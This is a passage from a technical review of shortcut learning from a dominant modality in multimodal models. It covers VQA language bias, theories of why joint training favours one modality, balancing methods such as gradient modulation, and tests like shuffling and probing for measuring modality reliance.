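# Shortcut Learning from a Dominant Modality in Multimodal Models, and Debiasing by Causal Effects

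## What a modality shortcut is

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes two or more kinds of input and produces one output. Each kind of input, such as images, text, audio, thermal images or the link structure of a graph, is a *modality*. For example, one model may label a video clip from its picture and soundtrack, and another may find pedestrians using colour and thermal cameras. Engineers combine modalities because one can supply information that another lacks, as when a speaker's tone of voice clarifies an ambiguous sentence. But a trained model often relies on one modality and makes little use of the others. The modality its predictions depend on most is its *dominant modality*. Dominance can be a defect or can suit the task, depending on its cause.

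### Encoders, fusion and scores

Most of these models have three parts. An *encoder* for each modality turns the raw input into a list of numbers, a representation that keeps the features useful for the task. A *fusion* step combines the representations. A classifier then gives each candidate answer a *score* (or logit), an unnormalised number, and the answer with the highest score wins. Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, write this for a model that answers questions about images as

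f(v, q) = c(m(e₁(v), e₂(q)))

where v is the image, q the question, e₁ and e₂ the two encoders, m the fusion step and c the classifier. In their own baseline the image encoder produces a set of vectors, one for each region of the picture, and the question encoder produces a single vector. A function named softmax converts the scores to probabilities, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the correct answer on the training examples. Nothing in that objective specifies which input the score should come from.

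Designs differ in where they fuse the modalities, and the terms for this have changed. In the older usage, recorded in the survey *Multimodal Machine Learning* (2017), early fusion joins the features of all modalities as soon as they are extracted, often by placing one list of numbers after the other. Late fusion makes a separate prediction from each modality and then combines the predictions. Joint or intermediate fusion merges learned representations inside the network and trains the whole network end to end; *MILES* (2025) describes it as the most common setting. Researchers who work on today's large models use the terms differently. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025), late fusion means that a vision encoder processes the image first and passes the result to a language model, while early fusion means that a single network processes text and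 image patches with almost no modality-specific parts. A late-fusion model in this newer sense produces only one set of answer scores, so it does not fit the 2017 definition of late fusion.

The difference affects how a researcher can measure what one modality contributes. If each modality reaches its own decision, its scores can be read directly. A jointly fused network usually doesn't produce separate scores, so the researcher has to add a *unimodal branch*, which scores the answers from one modality alone, beside the *fused branch*, which scores them from the combination, or feed the network an empty image or an empty sentence and record the output. Neither is needed if the fusion step only concatenates the two representations and the classifier is linear. Wei, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *PDMP* that the final score is then exactly the sum of a part from each modality.

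### Bananas and tennis

Much of the early evidence comes from visual question answering (VQA), where a model receives a photograph and a question about it and returns a short answer. The first large VQA dataset held about 204,000 images and 614,000 questions, with ten human answers to each question. Models usually choose from a fixed list of answers, such as the 1,000 or 3,000 most frequent in the training data. *VQA* (2015), which introduced the dataset, gives the example question "What sport are they playing?" with a list of candidate answers that includes "yes", "2", "red", "scissors", "baseball" and "frisbee". A model can legitimately use the question alone to rule out most of that list.

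In the standard example of a modality shortcut, a model is given a photograph of green bananas and the question "What colour are the bananas?" It answers "yellow". Most bananas in its training data were yellow and very few were green, so during training the words of the question were nearly enough to get the answer right. Cadene and colleagues explain that linking "what", "color" and "bananas" to "yellow" is much easier to learn than finding the banana in the image and assessing its colour.

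Rules of this kind were often right on the first version of the dataset, VQA v1.0. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the sport questions, "2" to 39% of the "How many" questions, and "yes" to 87% of the questions that began "Do you see a ...". This was partly because annotators wrote the questions while looking at the image, and people seldom ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture that has none.

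The percentages describe a dataset from 2015 and do not measure how much present-day systems rely on the wording of a question. They did change how researchers built their tests, though. Goyal and colleagues saw that the same question needed different answers for different images. Balancing the answers across the whole dataset would not help, because a question's opening words would still predict its answer. The researchers therefore showed crowd workers 24 similar photographs and asked them to pick one that gave the same question a different answer. The workers found none for 22% of the questions, and the colour of bananas was one of the difficult cases. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, was better balanced, but a model that received only the question still got about 43% right.

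That figure shows how accurate a model can be without the image, but not whether a model given the image also relies on the question alone. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) tested this by splitting the data differently. Questions were grouped by their opening words and correct answer, and each group went wholly into the training set or wholly into the test set. In the split made from the first version of the dataset, the most frequent answer to "what sport" was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test, while the kind of photograph stayed the same. A second split, VQA-CP v2, was made from VQA v2, and the change from the original split to the new one cut the question-only model's accuracy from 43.0% to 16.0%. Two models that received the image also lost accuracy: Stacked Attention Networks fell from 52.0% to 25.0%, and Multimodal Compact Bilinear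 Pooling, the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, fell from 59.7% to 36.3%. The change is harsher than most that a deployed model would face, since the test pairs each type of question with answers that training never paired it with. Even so, a model that based its answers on the photograph should have lost much less.

### The definition

The general concept of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on the training data and on test data from the same source, but fails on an *out-of-distribution test*, where inputs and answers are related differently than in the training set. The paper's toy example is a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the other two corners.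 At least three rules solve this problem: classifying by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. Nothing in the training images indicated that shape was the intended rule. The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

In multimodal models, a *modality shortcut* is a rule that predicts the answer from one modality, works on the training distribution and fails when that distribution changes. An example is answering "yellow" whenever the question is about the color of bananas. All three parts of the definition are needed. If a rule uses only the question but still works when the data change, it is a valid rule that needs only one modality. A rule that already fails on ordinary test data is an ordinary error, which the usual benchmark will detect.

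### Informative, quickly learned, unstable

The literature often confuses three properties that a dominant modality may have: it may carry more information about the answer than the other modalities, the network may learn it faster, or its link to the answer may fail to hold when the data changes.

Two audio-visual datasets that Wei and colleagues compare show that the dominant modality is not always the more informative one. AVE consists of ten-second videos in 28 classes of event. A model trained on the sound alone gets 62.2% right, a model trained on the picture alone 31.4%, and a joint model 66.2%. Sound dominates the joint model, as it should, since it is the more informative modality. Three published methods for evening out the influence of the modalities lowered the joint model's accuracy to between 63.6% and 65.6%, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the methods holding the sound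 back. Other methods in the same comparison, which also work on each modality separately, raised it. CREMA-D is a set of clips of people expressing six emotions. Sound dominates training there too, but the picture is more informative, with 62.2% accuracy alone against 57.3% for sound. The joint model reaches 58.8%, so adding sound to the picture lowered accuracy. *MOSAIC* (2026) reports from earlier work that joint training tends to fit the easiest modality first and leave the others under-trained.

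Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) name these two properties in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and *availability* is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. They built artificial data with two features, one of which matched the label 90% of the time and the other less often, and then amplified the signal of the less predictive feature. With enough amplification, the networks came to rely on it more than on the better feature. Similarly, in pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard image network favoured the larger shape even though that shape's colour predicted the label less reliably. Both features were in a single input in these experiments, so the result applies to whole modalities only by analogy, but the analogy fits CREMA-D well.

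Instability is a separate matter from both. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Out-of-distribution Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, found that in MOSEI, a set of video clips labeled with the speaker's sentiment, the word "movie" appears more often in negative clips than in positive ones. A model can learn this correlation and label a clip negative because someone says "movie". This helps on test clips from the same collection, but the correlation comes from which clips the collectors happened to gather, and it could reverse in another collection.

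Only the third property, an unstable link, is always a fault. A model should give more weight to a more informative modality. Fast learning does no harm when the modality learned faster is also the more accurate one, as in AVE. When it does harm, as in CREMA-D, an ordinary test reveals the problem, because a model with fewer inputs scores higher. An ordinary test doesn't reveal an unstable link, because the usual test set contains the same link as the training set, so the shortcut raises the reported accuracy until the data change. For the same reason, the single-modality accuracies above cannot establish that a modality is safe to rely on, since CREMA-D's training and test clips came from one random split of the same recordings.

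One modality can have all three properties, and it usually mixes reliable and unreliable links. In the banana question, "what colour" limits the answers to names of colours, which is reliable in any dataset, but "bananas" favours yellow, a link that doesn't hold in every dataset. In *Counterfactual VQA*, Niu, Tang and colleagues call the first good language context and the second bad language bias. In sentiment analysis, a transcript may contain both "great", a reliable cue, and "movie", an unreliable one. Leaving out the dominant modality would remove much of the evidence along with the shortcut.

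### Which modality dominates

The dominant modality changes with the task. In sentiment analysis it is text, because people's words tend to reveal their opinion more clearly than their face or voice does. In food classification it is the image. In *See-Saw Modality Balance*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models on paired images and text, then replaced the text with an empty string or the image with blank pixels at test time. Accuracy fell far more without the image on UPMC Food-101, a food dataset, and more without the text on Hateful Memes, where the task is to recognise hateful content. On MM-IMDb, where the task is to sort films by genre, the two drops were about equal. Kwon and colleagues froze the pretrained encoders and trained only the layers on top, so the pattern may be partly due to the encoders as well as the tasks.

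In pedestrian detection with paired colour and thermal cameras, the thermal image is the dominant modality. Thermal sensors pick up a person's outline by day and by night, so pedestrians in the usual training data always have a heat signature. *Causal Mode Multiplexer* (2024) shows a resulting error, in which a detector missed a firefighter who was plainly visible in the colour image, because the thermal image showed no matching figure.

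The camera view can play the same role in robot control. A robot policy, the program that turns inputs into movements, may receive both a camera view and a written instruction. If each scene in its training data comes with only one instruction, the view alone is enough to determine the correct movement, and the policy can do well in training without using the instruction. When the robot is later given a new instruction in a familiar scene, it may carry out the old one.

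### The remedy in outline

Niu and colleagues proposed a correction for visual question answering that leaves the biased training data unchanged and adjusts the scores used to choose an answer. The method first estimates the score each answer would get if the model received only the dominant input, known in causal inference as that input's direct effect. It then subtracts this estimate from the answer's score when the model has all its inputs, and chooses the answer with the highest remaining score.

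## How joint training comes to favour one modality

The subtraction outlined above acts on a model that already relies on one input. The model develops that reliance during training, when all its encoders are adjusted together using a single measure of error.

### One error signal for every encoder

Take the simplest case from the previous section, in which a linear classifier receives the concatenated representations z₁ and z₂ of two encoders and the scores are a sum:

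s = W₁z₁ + W₂z₂

where W₁ and W₂ are the classifier's weights for the two modalities. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities p. The usual training loss, called cross-entropy, is L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct answer y. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of this loss, which is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the other way. For the parameters θ₁ of the first encoder, the chain rule gives

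∂L/∂θ₁ = (∂z₁/∂θ₁)ᵀ W₁ᵀ (p − e_y)

where e_y is a list with a 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other answer. The formula for the second encoder has 2 in place of 1. The last factor, p − e_y, is the error at the output, and both encoders share it. It shrinks towards zero once the model gives the correct answer a probability near 1, whichever modality that probability came from. From then on the second encoder receives almost no correction, even if its representation is still poor.

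The other two factors differ between the modalities and can widen the gap. Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos (2026), in *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, start from the same chain rule and note that the gradient for the dominant encoder can be far larger than those for the other encoders. In one training run they show on CMU-MOSI, a set of video clips labelled with the speaker's sentiment, the text loss fell quickly while the sound and picture losses stayed largely flat. The combined model's loss followed the text curve.

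A small example illustrates the shared factor. Suppose there are two possible answers, and each modality has one feature that always indicates the right one. The feature has size 3 in the first modality and size 1 in the second, so the first is easier to learn but no more reliable. The model has one weight per feature, starting at zero. Let a and b be the amounts that the first and second modalities add to the right answer's score minus the wrong one's. The error signal is then 1 − 1/(1 + e^−(a+b)). Each small training step raises a and b in the ratio 9 to 1, because a feature's size multiplies both the gradient of its weight and the weight's effect on the score.

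| Training time | a | b | Error signal | b if the second modality trains alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| T | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.047 | 0.86 |
| About 18 × T | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.0025 | 3.64 |

Trained alone, the second modality would have ended with a contribution six times as large. The difference doesn't show up on the training data because the joint model gets every example right. If the first feature later points to the wrong answer, the lead becomes −5.4 + 0.6 = −4.8, and the model is wrong with more than 99% confidence.

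### The greedy learner hypothesis

When a network trains on several modalities, one tends to crowd out the others. To make this observation testable, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) hypothesised in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* that a multimodal network comes to rely on the modality it can learn from fastest and does not go on to learn from the others.

Their network differs from the one above. It has a branch for each modality, and fusion modules between the branches let each branch rescale its features using information from the other. Each branch makes its own prediction, the model averages the two, and training minimises the sum of the two branches' losses. A branch can therefore lower its loss either by improving its own encoder or by using what the other branch has already learned.

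To measure the imbalance, Wu and colleagues defined the *conditional utilisation rate*. For a model that receives a colour video and a depth video, the rate for depth given colour is

u(depth | colour) = (A − A′) / A

where A is the test accuracy of the colour branch with the fusion modules working normally. A′ is the accuracy of the same branch after the researchers replace what arrives from the depth branch with its average over the training set. In a model trained to recognise hand gestures, u(depth | colour) was 0.63 and u(colour | depth) was 0.01. Without depth information the colour branch lost most of its accuracy, while the depth branch hardly needed colour.

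A single model could favour one modality by chance, so Wu and colleagues trained 80 models on coloured digits, 27 on 3D objects seen from front and back, and 60 on hand gestures, with random starting weights and a range of learning rates. They also trained control models that received the same modality twice. The difference between the two utilisation rates averaged about zero in the controls. With two distinct modalities, its average size was about 0.3 for the digits, 0.1 for the objects and 0.4 for the gestures. Which modality the model favours therefore depends on the inputs and not only on chance. Stronger L1 regularisation, a penalty that pushes parameters towards zero, made the imbalance worse in the 3D-object models.

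The evidence that learning speed causes the imbalance is less direct. Wu and colleagues estimated speed from the size of the parameter updates in each part of the network, relative to the size of the parameters. They found that differences in speed had much the same distribution as differences in utilisation. They then tried to correct the imbalance during training. Whenever one modality got too far ahead, their algorithm fixed one fusion signal at its recent average for a few steps, so that the lagging branch had to learn from its own input.

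| Test accuracy (%) | Best single modality | Ordinary joint training | Re-balanced at random | Re-balanced by measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured and grey digits | 99.1 | 45.3 | 74.1 | 91.0 |
| 3D objects | 89.3 | 90.1 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Hand gestures, from scratch | 77.6 | 79.8 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
| Hand gestures, pretrained | 79.0 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 83.8 |

The digit data are a clear example of a modality shortcut. Each example pairs a grey image of a digit with a coloured one, and the colour predicts the digit well in training but poorly in the evaluation data. The jointly trained model relied on the colour, and re-balancing recovered most of the lost accuracy. The gains on natural data are small. On gestures they are within the spread between repeated runs, and on 3D objects random re-balancing did as well as re-balancing guided by speed. The diagnosis has held up better than the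 algorithm, which also showed little benefit in later comparisons. Two papers discussed below put its effect at between −1.5 and +1.4 points on audio-visual benchmarks.

### Modality competition

The greedy learner hypothesis assumes that networks learn some modalities faster than others. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proved that, in a simplified network with late fusion, a small early advantage can decide which modality the network favours.

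The data model has K classes, and each class has its own feature direction in each modality. An example's input in modality r is a mixture of a few of these directions plus noise. Usually the true class's direction has the largest coefficient, and the modality is sufficient to identify the class. With a small probability μ_r, the true class's coefficient is smaller than the others, and that modality alone is insufficient. The network has one layer of neurons per modality and adds up their outputs. The neurons use a smoothed ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs, proportional to x^q for small positive inputs (q is at least 3), and linear for large ones.

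For each class and modality, the proof tracks Γ, the largest overlap between the class's feature direction and any neuron assigned to that class. The proof shows that training has two phases.

In the first, all overlaps are small, and each grows approximately by

Γ ← Γ + ηA·Γ^(q−1)

where η is the learning rate and A is roughly constant. Growth of this kind magnifies a lead. With q = 3, suppose one modality starts at 0.011 and the other at 0.010. When the first reaches 1, the second is only at about 0.1, so a lead of 10% has become a factor of ten. The winner depends on the strength of the modality's signal and on the random starting weights. Even a modality with a much weaker signal has a real, if small, chance of winning a class.

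The second phase starts when the winning modality's neurons reach the linear part of the activation function. The training loss then falls quickly, while the losing modality's overlap stays near its starting level until training has almost converged. The error signal fades as it did in the first example, but here the losing modality has learned almost nothing by then.

Huang and colleagues proved three results that hold with high probability for large K. A network trained on modality r alone reaches zero training error and a test error of about μ_r, so it fails only on the insufficient examples. A jointly trained network also reaches zero training error, but at least one of its encoders, tested by itself, has a test error of at least 1/K. The joint network's own test error is about p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each modality wins. This is a weighted average of the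 two single-modality errors, so it cannot be lower than the smaller of the two. If the error rates are 5% and 15%, and the better modality wins 70% of the time, joint training gives an error of 8%.

The paper describes an error of 1/K as "almost random guessing", which overstates the theorem. With 100 classes, random guessing is wrong 99% of the time, while the theorem guarantees an error of at least 1%. The averaging result is more informative. Both results concern shallow networks with a fixed output layer, but an experiment on product classification from images and text was consistent with them. Encoders taken from the joint model and tested separately did worse than encoders trained separately, and for some classes the image encoder's accuracy fell to zero.

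### Unimodal phases and the depth of fusion

Linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between their layers, are simple enough to show how the point of fusion matters. Suppose the target is the sum of two uncorrelated inputs with variances 4 and 1, the loss is squared error, and every weight starts at 0.01. In a late-fusion version, each input passes through two weights of its own before the results are added. When the product of the first input's weights has reached 99% of its final value, the second input's product is at only 0.3% of its own, so the network is effectively unimodal for a long stretch of training.

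With earlier fusion, each input has one weight of its own, and the sum of the weighted inputs is multiplied by one shared weight. At the same 99% point, the second input has reached nearly half of its final value, because the gradient for its own weight is multiplied by the shared weight, which has already grown large as the model learned the first input. In the late-fusion version, the corresponding weight belongs to the second input alone and is still tiny. Each extra layer a modality has to itself before fusion multiplies its early gradients by another small weight, so it starts learning more slowly.

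A missing error signal does not cause the delay in this example, because the first input cannot explain the second input's share of the target. The remaining error eventually leads the network to learn the second input. But real modalities overlap, and a large network can also fit the remaining training examples by memorising them from the modality it already uses. Kaffeza and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Zhang, Latham and Saxe in which the unimodal phase is temporary, but the bias it leaves can be permanent and gradient modulation, the usual remedy, cannot fully correct it.

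### Lagging or damaged

All three accounts describe the weaker modality as late or neglected. *GeoBalance* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this modality's representation can also deteriorate. The paper measures the number of directions over which examples of the same class vary as tr(S)²/tr(S²), where S is the within-class scatter matrix and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It also measures the distance between class averages relative to the spread within classes. When both quantities fall below their early-training values, the paper calls this *manifold modality collapse*.

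Their method repairs the weak modality only when both quantities drop below 70% of the early reference. It pulls that modality's classes towards evenly spaced target directions, discourages variation from concentrating in a few dimensions, and removes any part of the joint gradient that would undo the repair. On CREMA-D, the emotion clips introduced earlier, the full method reached 87.3%, compared with 70.9% when the repair was always on, so the timing matters a great deal. The method nearly doubles the training time.

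Whether collapse is a distinct failure is less settled than the accuracy results. By definition, collapse requires both the number of directions and class separation to decline, but in ordinary joint training on CREMA-D, the number of directions falls while class separation improves slightly. With frozen pretrained encoders, an older method that re-weights the modalities' losses beat GeoBalance on four of six benchmarks. Xiong and colleagues take this to mean that repair helps where the representation is the bottleneck.

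### Slowing the faster modality

If one encoder learns too fast, the obvious response is to slow it down. *Gradient modulation* multiplies each encoder's gradient by its own coefficient:

θ_m ← θ_m − η·k_m·∂L/∂θ_m

When every k_m equals 1, this is ordinary training. On-the-fly Gradient Modulation (OGM), the method later papers most often compare against, estimates during training how well each modality's own output predicts the labels, and sets k_m below 1 for the modality that predicts them best. A variant called OGM-GE also adds random noise to the updates to improve generalisation. Adaptive Gradient Modulation (AGM) bases the coefficients on an estimate of each modality's contribution to the prediction. Prototypical Modal Rebalance (PMR) changes the loss instead, using each example's distance from the typical representation of its class.

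In the two-feature example, k₁ = 1/9 would make the modalities grow at the same rate. Each would have contributed 1.5 when their combined lead reached 3, but reaching that lead would take five times as long. The slower training is worthwhile if the two features are equally reliable, as they are in the example. However, the coefficient depends only on which modality is ahead, not on why it is ahead.

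Modalities can also be trained without a common signal. *MOSAIC* gives each modality its own parameters and its own loss, weighted by how much each task depends on that modality. On a corpus of Japanese conversation, its average score over four tasks was 7.4 points higher than a fusion model's.

### The dispute over balance

Most modulation methods assume that the modalities should learn at similar rates or contribute about equally. In 2026 several papers attacked that aim.

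Wei and colleagues measured the balance between modalities with a ratio, w, which is the total size of the sound scores divided by the total size of the picture scores. Moving w to 1 helped on CREMA-D, although the best value there was 0.71, which favours the picture. It hurt on AVE, where sound is the better modality. They concluded that the modality that is most accurate when trained alone should lead joint training, and that joint models do badly because they under-train it.

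The PDMP method first trains a separate model on each modality to find which is more accurate and which learns faster. It then multiplies the more accurate modality's gradient by a factor γ greater than 1. It divides the other modality's gradient by γ if that modality learns faster, and otherwise multiplies it by γ too. The best γ on CREMA-D was 15, so PDMP multiplied the picture encoder's gradient by 15 and divided the sound encoder's by 15. Accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 58.8% for ordinary joint training, 64.3% for OGM-GE and 73.5% for the best competing method.

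The theoretical argument for PDMP is weak. Its claim is that the best weights for two modalities are proportional to the mutual information between each modality's scores and the label. This cannot hold in general, because multiplying all of one modality's scores by ten cuts its best weight to a tenth but leaves its mutual information unchanged.

The experiments are stronger, though not all of them test the idea. On AVE, PDMP scales both gradients up equally, so it gives neither modality priority. It raised accuracy there from 66.2% to 71.3%, but just raising the learning rate fifteenfold gave 69.2%. Its lead over the next-best method on AVE is 0.36 points in the results table but is reported as 2.18 points in the text. On CREMA-D, the higher learning rate gave only 63.5%, so most of the gain there comes from treating the modalities differently. The tables don't include a picture-only model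 trained with the larger gradient, which would show how close the picture alone could get to the 80.2%.

The group behind GeoBalance had objected to equal contributions a few months earlier. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forced Modality Balance*, argue that pushing a modality with little information to contribute as much as the others makes it fit noise. Their method, IIBalance, gives each modality a budget. They train a classifier on each modality alone and compute

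B_m = average of (1 − H_m)

over the training examples, where H_m is the entropy of the classifier's prediction, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means an even spread over all classes. A softmax with temperature 0.07 turns these values into shares. Budgets of 0.8 and 0.7, for example, become shares of about 81% and 19%. During training, the method pulls the weaker modalities towards the class averages of the strongest one, more firmly the further their share lies below its share. At test time it weights each modality by its share and by its certainty about the example at hand.

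The budget favours a confident modality, even if its confidence comes from memorising training examples or finding a shortcut in them. The budget also accounts for little of the result. Replacing it with equal shares lowered scores by 0.8 to 1.4 points on three audio-visual benchmarks, while removing the alignment stage lowered them by 2.7 to 4.1. A gradient-modulation method called GGDM scored within 1.2 points of IIBalance on all three and beat it on CREMA-D, 87.1% to 86.5%, although the paper claims the best performance on every benchmark.

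Nor can anyone settle the matter by setting the papers' scores side by side, as their CREMA-D results show:

| Accuracy on CREMA-D (%) | Encoders | Joint training | OGM-GE | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, PDMP | ResNet-18 for both modalities | 58.8 | 64.3 | 80.2 |
| Xiong and colleagues, IIBalance | MobileNetV2 for the picture, recurrent network for the sound | 70.8 | 71.1 | 86.5 |
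| Xiong and colleagues, GeoBalance | Pretrained ResNet-18, frozen | 65.5 | 67.5 | 77.7 |

The baselines differ by 12 points, and the gain from the same balancing method ranges from 0.3 to 5.5 points. A weak baseline leaves more room for improvement by any method that trains the encoders harder.

Kaffeza and colleagues tried to remove that problem by keeping the network the same. On two sentiment datasets, they compared plain concatenation with OGM, OGM-GE, AGM, PMR and ReconBoost, which trains the encoders in alternation. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and averaged the results over five runs. With text and picture on CMU-MOSI, concatenation scored 74.4%, and the balancing methods changed that by −0.9 to +1.2 points. With sound and picture, all of them scored below concatenation, by 1.2 to 7.6 points. On the larger CMU-MOSEI, no method changed accuracy by as much as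 one point. Training each encoder separately before joining them did better than any balancing method whenever text was among the inputs. ReconBoost's small gains on CMU-MOSEI with text and picture disappeared when the researchers changed the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates.

These results are consistent with the gains on CREMA-D, where the faster modality is the less informative one. In sentiment analysis, text is usually both the fastest and the most informative modality, so slowing it brings little benefit. Kaffeza and colleagues conclude more generally that losses and gradients show how fast a modality fits the training data, not how much it will help on new data, and they want methods to assess each modality by its accuracy on held-out examples.

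Two synthetic tests support them. In the first, neither modality was informative alone, but together they determined the answer. A fusion model reached 88%, and OGM lowered that to 76%.

The second test paired a modality that was fast to learn with one that was slow to learn but informative. When the fast modality carried a real signal, OGM-GE suppressed it and accuracy fell from 99.2% to 97.4%. When the fast modality was a pure shortcut, perfectly predictive in training but useless at test time, OGM-GE suppressed it just as strongly. Suppression was the right response to the shortcut, but test accuracy was 10.1% with or without the method. Training accuracy was 100% in both cases, so the slowed shortcut had probably still fitted the training set and left too little error signal for the slower modality to learn from.

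## How reliance on one modality is measured

In the synthetic tests above, the researchers knew which modality was the shortcut because they had put it there. With ordinary data they have to find out, and they can't do so from accuracy on the usual test set. They can test the data, the encoders or the finished model, but a result for one of these need not hold for the others.

### Training on one modality

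The simplest test is to train a separate model on one modality and compare its test accuracy with the multimodal model's and with the accuracy of always giving the most frequent answer. The question-only models described earlier are baselines of this kind.

*Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) applied the test to SocialIQ, a dataset about social situations. Each item has a video, a question and a proposed answer, and the model must decide whether the answer is correct. Always choosing the more frequent label got 57.1% right. The dataset's baseline model, which receives all three inputs, got 64.8%, but a classifier that received only the proposed answer got 68.7%. Correct answers tended to sound positive and incorrect ones negative, so an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier with no training on SocialIQ got 66.7%.

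A strong single-modality baseline shows that a shortcut is available in the data, but not that the multimodal model uses it, because two models can reach similar accuracy in different ways. The single modality may also be a legitimate source of evidence, as sound is in AVE. A weak baseline is only limited evidence that there is no shortcut, because average accuracy over the test set can hide a shortcut that works on only some items.

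The test is most useful for judging a benchmark. *Unveiling Modality Bias* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites COSMOS, a collection of images and text for testing misinformation detectors, on which text-only methods can beat multimodal ones. A high score on COSMOS is therefore poor evidence that a detector compares the text with the picture.

### Blanking and shuffling

To test the multimodal model itself, a researcher leaves its weights alone and changes one input at test time. One way is to blank the input, as Kwon and colleagues did with empty strings and blank pixels. The conditional utilisation rate does something similar inside the network. The other way is to shuffle, so that each question, for example, arrives with the image from a randomly chosen test item. Gat and colleagues turned shuffling into a score:

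P_m = (A − A_m) / Z

Here A is the model's normal accuracy, and A_m is its accuracy with modality m shuffled. For comparisons between tasks, Z is 1 minus the accuracy of always giving the most frequent answer. For comparisons between models on one task, Z is A.

On SocialIQ, the baseline model depended on the proposed answers, the modality that contained the shortcut. Shuffling the answers cut its accuracy from 64.8% to 56.7%, about the same as always predicting the most frequent label. Shuffling the videos lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, and shuffling the questions lowered it by 0.5.

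Shuffling also exposed a problem with CSS, then the leading method on VQA-CP. CSS adds training examples made by masking objects or words and changing the answer. On yes/no questions it scored 83.1% with the right images and 82.5% with random ones. For questions starting with "has", the original training answers were all "no", while the test answers were mostly "yes". The added examples evened out the training answers, and CSS then answered "yes" every time. When Gat and colleagues trained an older method on the CSS samples without altering any image or question, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, close to CSS's 57.9%. They also report that CSS depends far more on the question than two other methods do, at 86% against 54% and 56%, but this seems to be an arithmetic error, because the accuracies in the same table give about 86% for all three.

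Blanking a modality and shuffling it can give different results. Suppose two answers are equally common, and a model's first modality gives the right answer a lead of 3 while its second adds a lead of 1. Blanking either modality leaves the total lead positive, so accuracy stays at 100% and neither modality seems to matter. Shuffling the first modality changes its contribution to −3 in half the examples, which makes their total −2 and lowers accuracy to 50%. Shuffling the second leaves a lead of at least 2, so accuracy stays at 100% even though the second modality affects the score.

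Measuring the change in the predicted probabilities avoids part of this problem. In *MSCR*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the probabilities before and after shuffling. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more, even if the top answer stays the same.

Neither version distinguishes using one modality alone from using both in combination. For example, a model might judge whether captions match pictures on a test set where half the pairs match and neither input alone gives any hint. The model gets every pair right by comparing the caption with the picture. After a researcher shuffles the captions, almost no pair matches, so the model answers "no match" almost every time and agrees with about half of the original labels. Shuffling the pictures has the same effect. Both modalities therefore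 get the highest possible score, though the model can't answer from either one alone. For this reason, *MSCR* treats sensitivity to shuffling as a proxy for reliance and not as a measure of what a modality contributes by itself.

*SHAPE* (2022) adds two objections to shuffling. First, shuffling creates a new data distribution, in which a question about a dog's collar may be paired with a photograph of a kitchen, and a model may behave differently on such pairs than on real ones. Second, some of the swapped-in inputs come from examples with the same label and others from examples with a different one. The two kinds of swap can push accuracy in opposite directions, in which case the average hides both effects.

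### Probing the encoders

A linear probe tests one encoder by training a linear classifier to predict the label from the encoder's output, while the encoder's weights stay fixed. If the classifier is accurate, the output contains information about the label that a linear classifier can use.

In *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (2026) run probes during joint training. Every 20 steps, they split a batch of training examples in two, train each modality's probe on one half and score it on the other. They smooth the scores over time and subtract the lowest from the highest to get what they call the "utilization gap". At the end of ordinary joint training, the gap was 26.8 percentage points on CREMA-D, 22.2 on CMU-MOSI and 1.7 on AVE. The name is misleading because the probes don't measure how much weight the joint classifier gives each modality, so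 a modality with a good representation may still go unused.

The figure also depends on the encoders and how the researcher trains the probes. With pretrained encoders, AVE appears balanced here, although Wei and colleagues found sound alone about twice as accurate as the picture alone. On CREMA-D, probes trained afterwards on the frozen encoders give a gap of about 12.5 points, less than half the running estimate.

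Vo and colleagues count a dataset as highly imbalanced if its gap exceeds 0.15, but they caution that two datasets are borderline. Twitter15 has a gap of 0.150, and CH-SIMS, a Chinese sentiment dataset, has a gap of 0.178. The standard deviations across five training runs were 0.096 and 0.086, respectively, so a few more runs could move either dataset across the threshold.

A gap also doesn't show whether the weaker encoder is undertrained or its modality contains little information about the label. Vo and colleagues can distinguish the two only afterwards, by strengthening the weaker encoder's gradient and checking whether its probe improves. On CREMA-D, where they also slowed the stronger encoder with OGM-GE, the weaker encoder's probe gained 9.4 points, so that encoder had been undertrained. On the sentiment datasets, the weaker representations hardly changed, which they interpret as a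 sign that those modalities are less informative. The evidence for this is weak, because the sentiment models used the optimiser Adam, which rescales each update and, according to the paper, cancels most of the increase in the gradient.

### Edits that change the prediction

The tests so far don't locate the part of an input that produced a particular answer. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for a small edit that changes the answer, then calculate how much of the change came from each modality. They call this method Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA).

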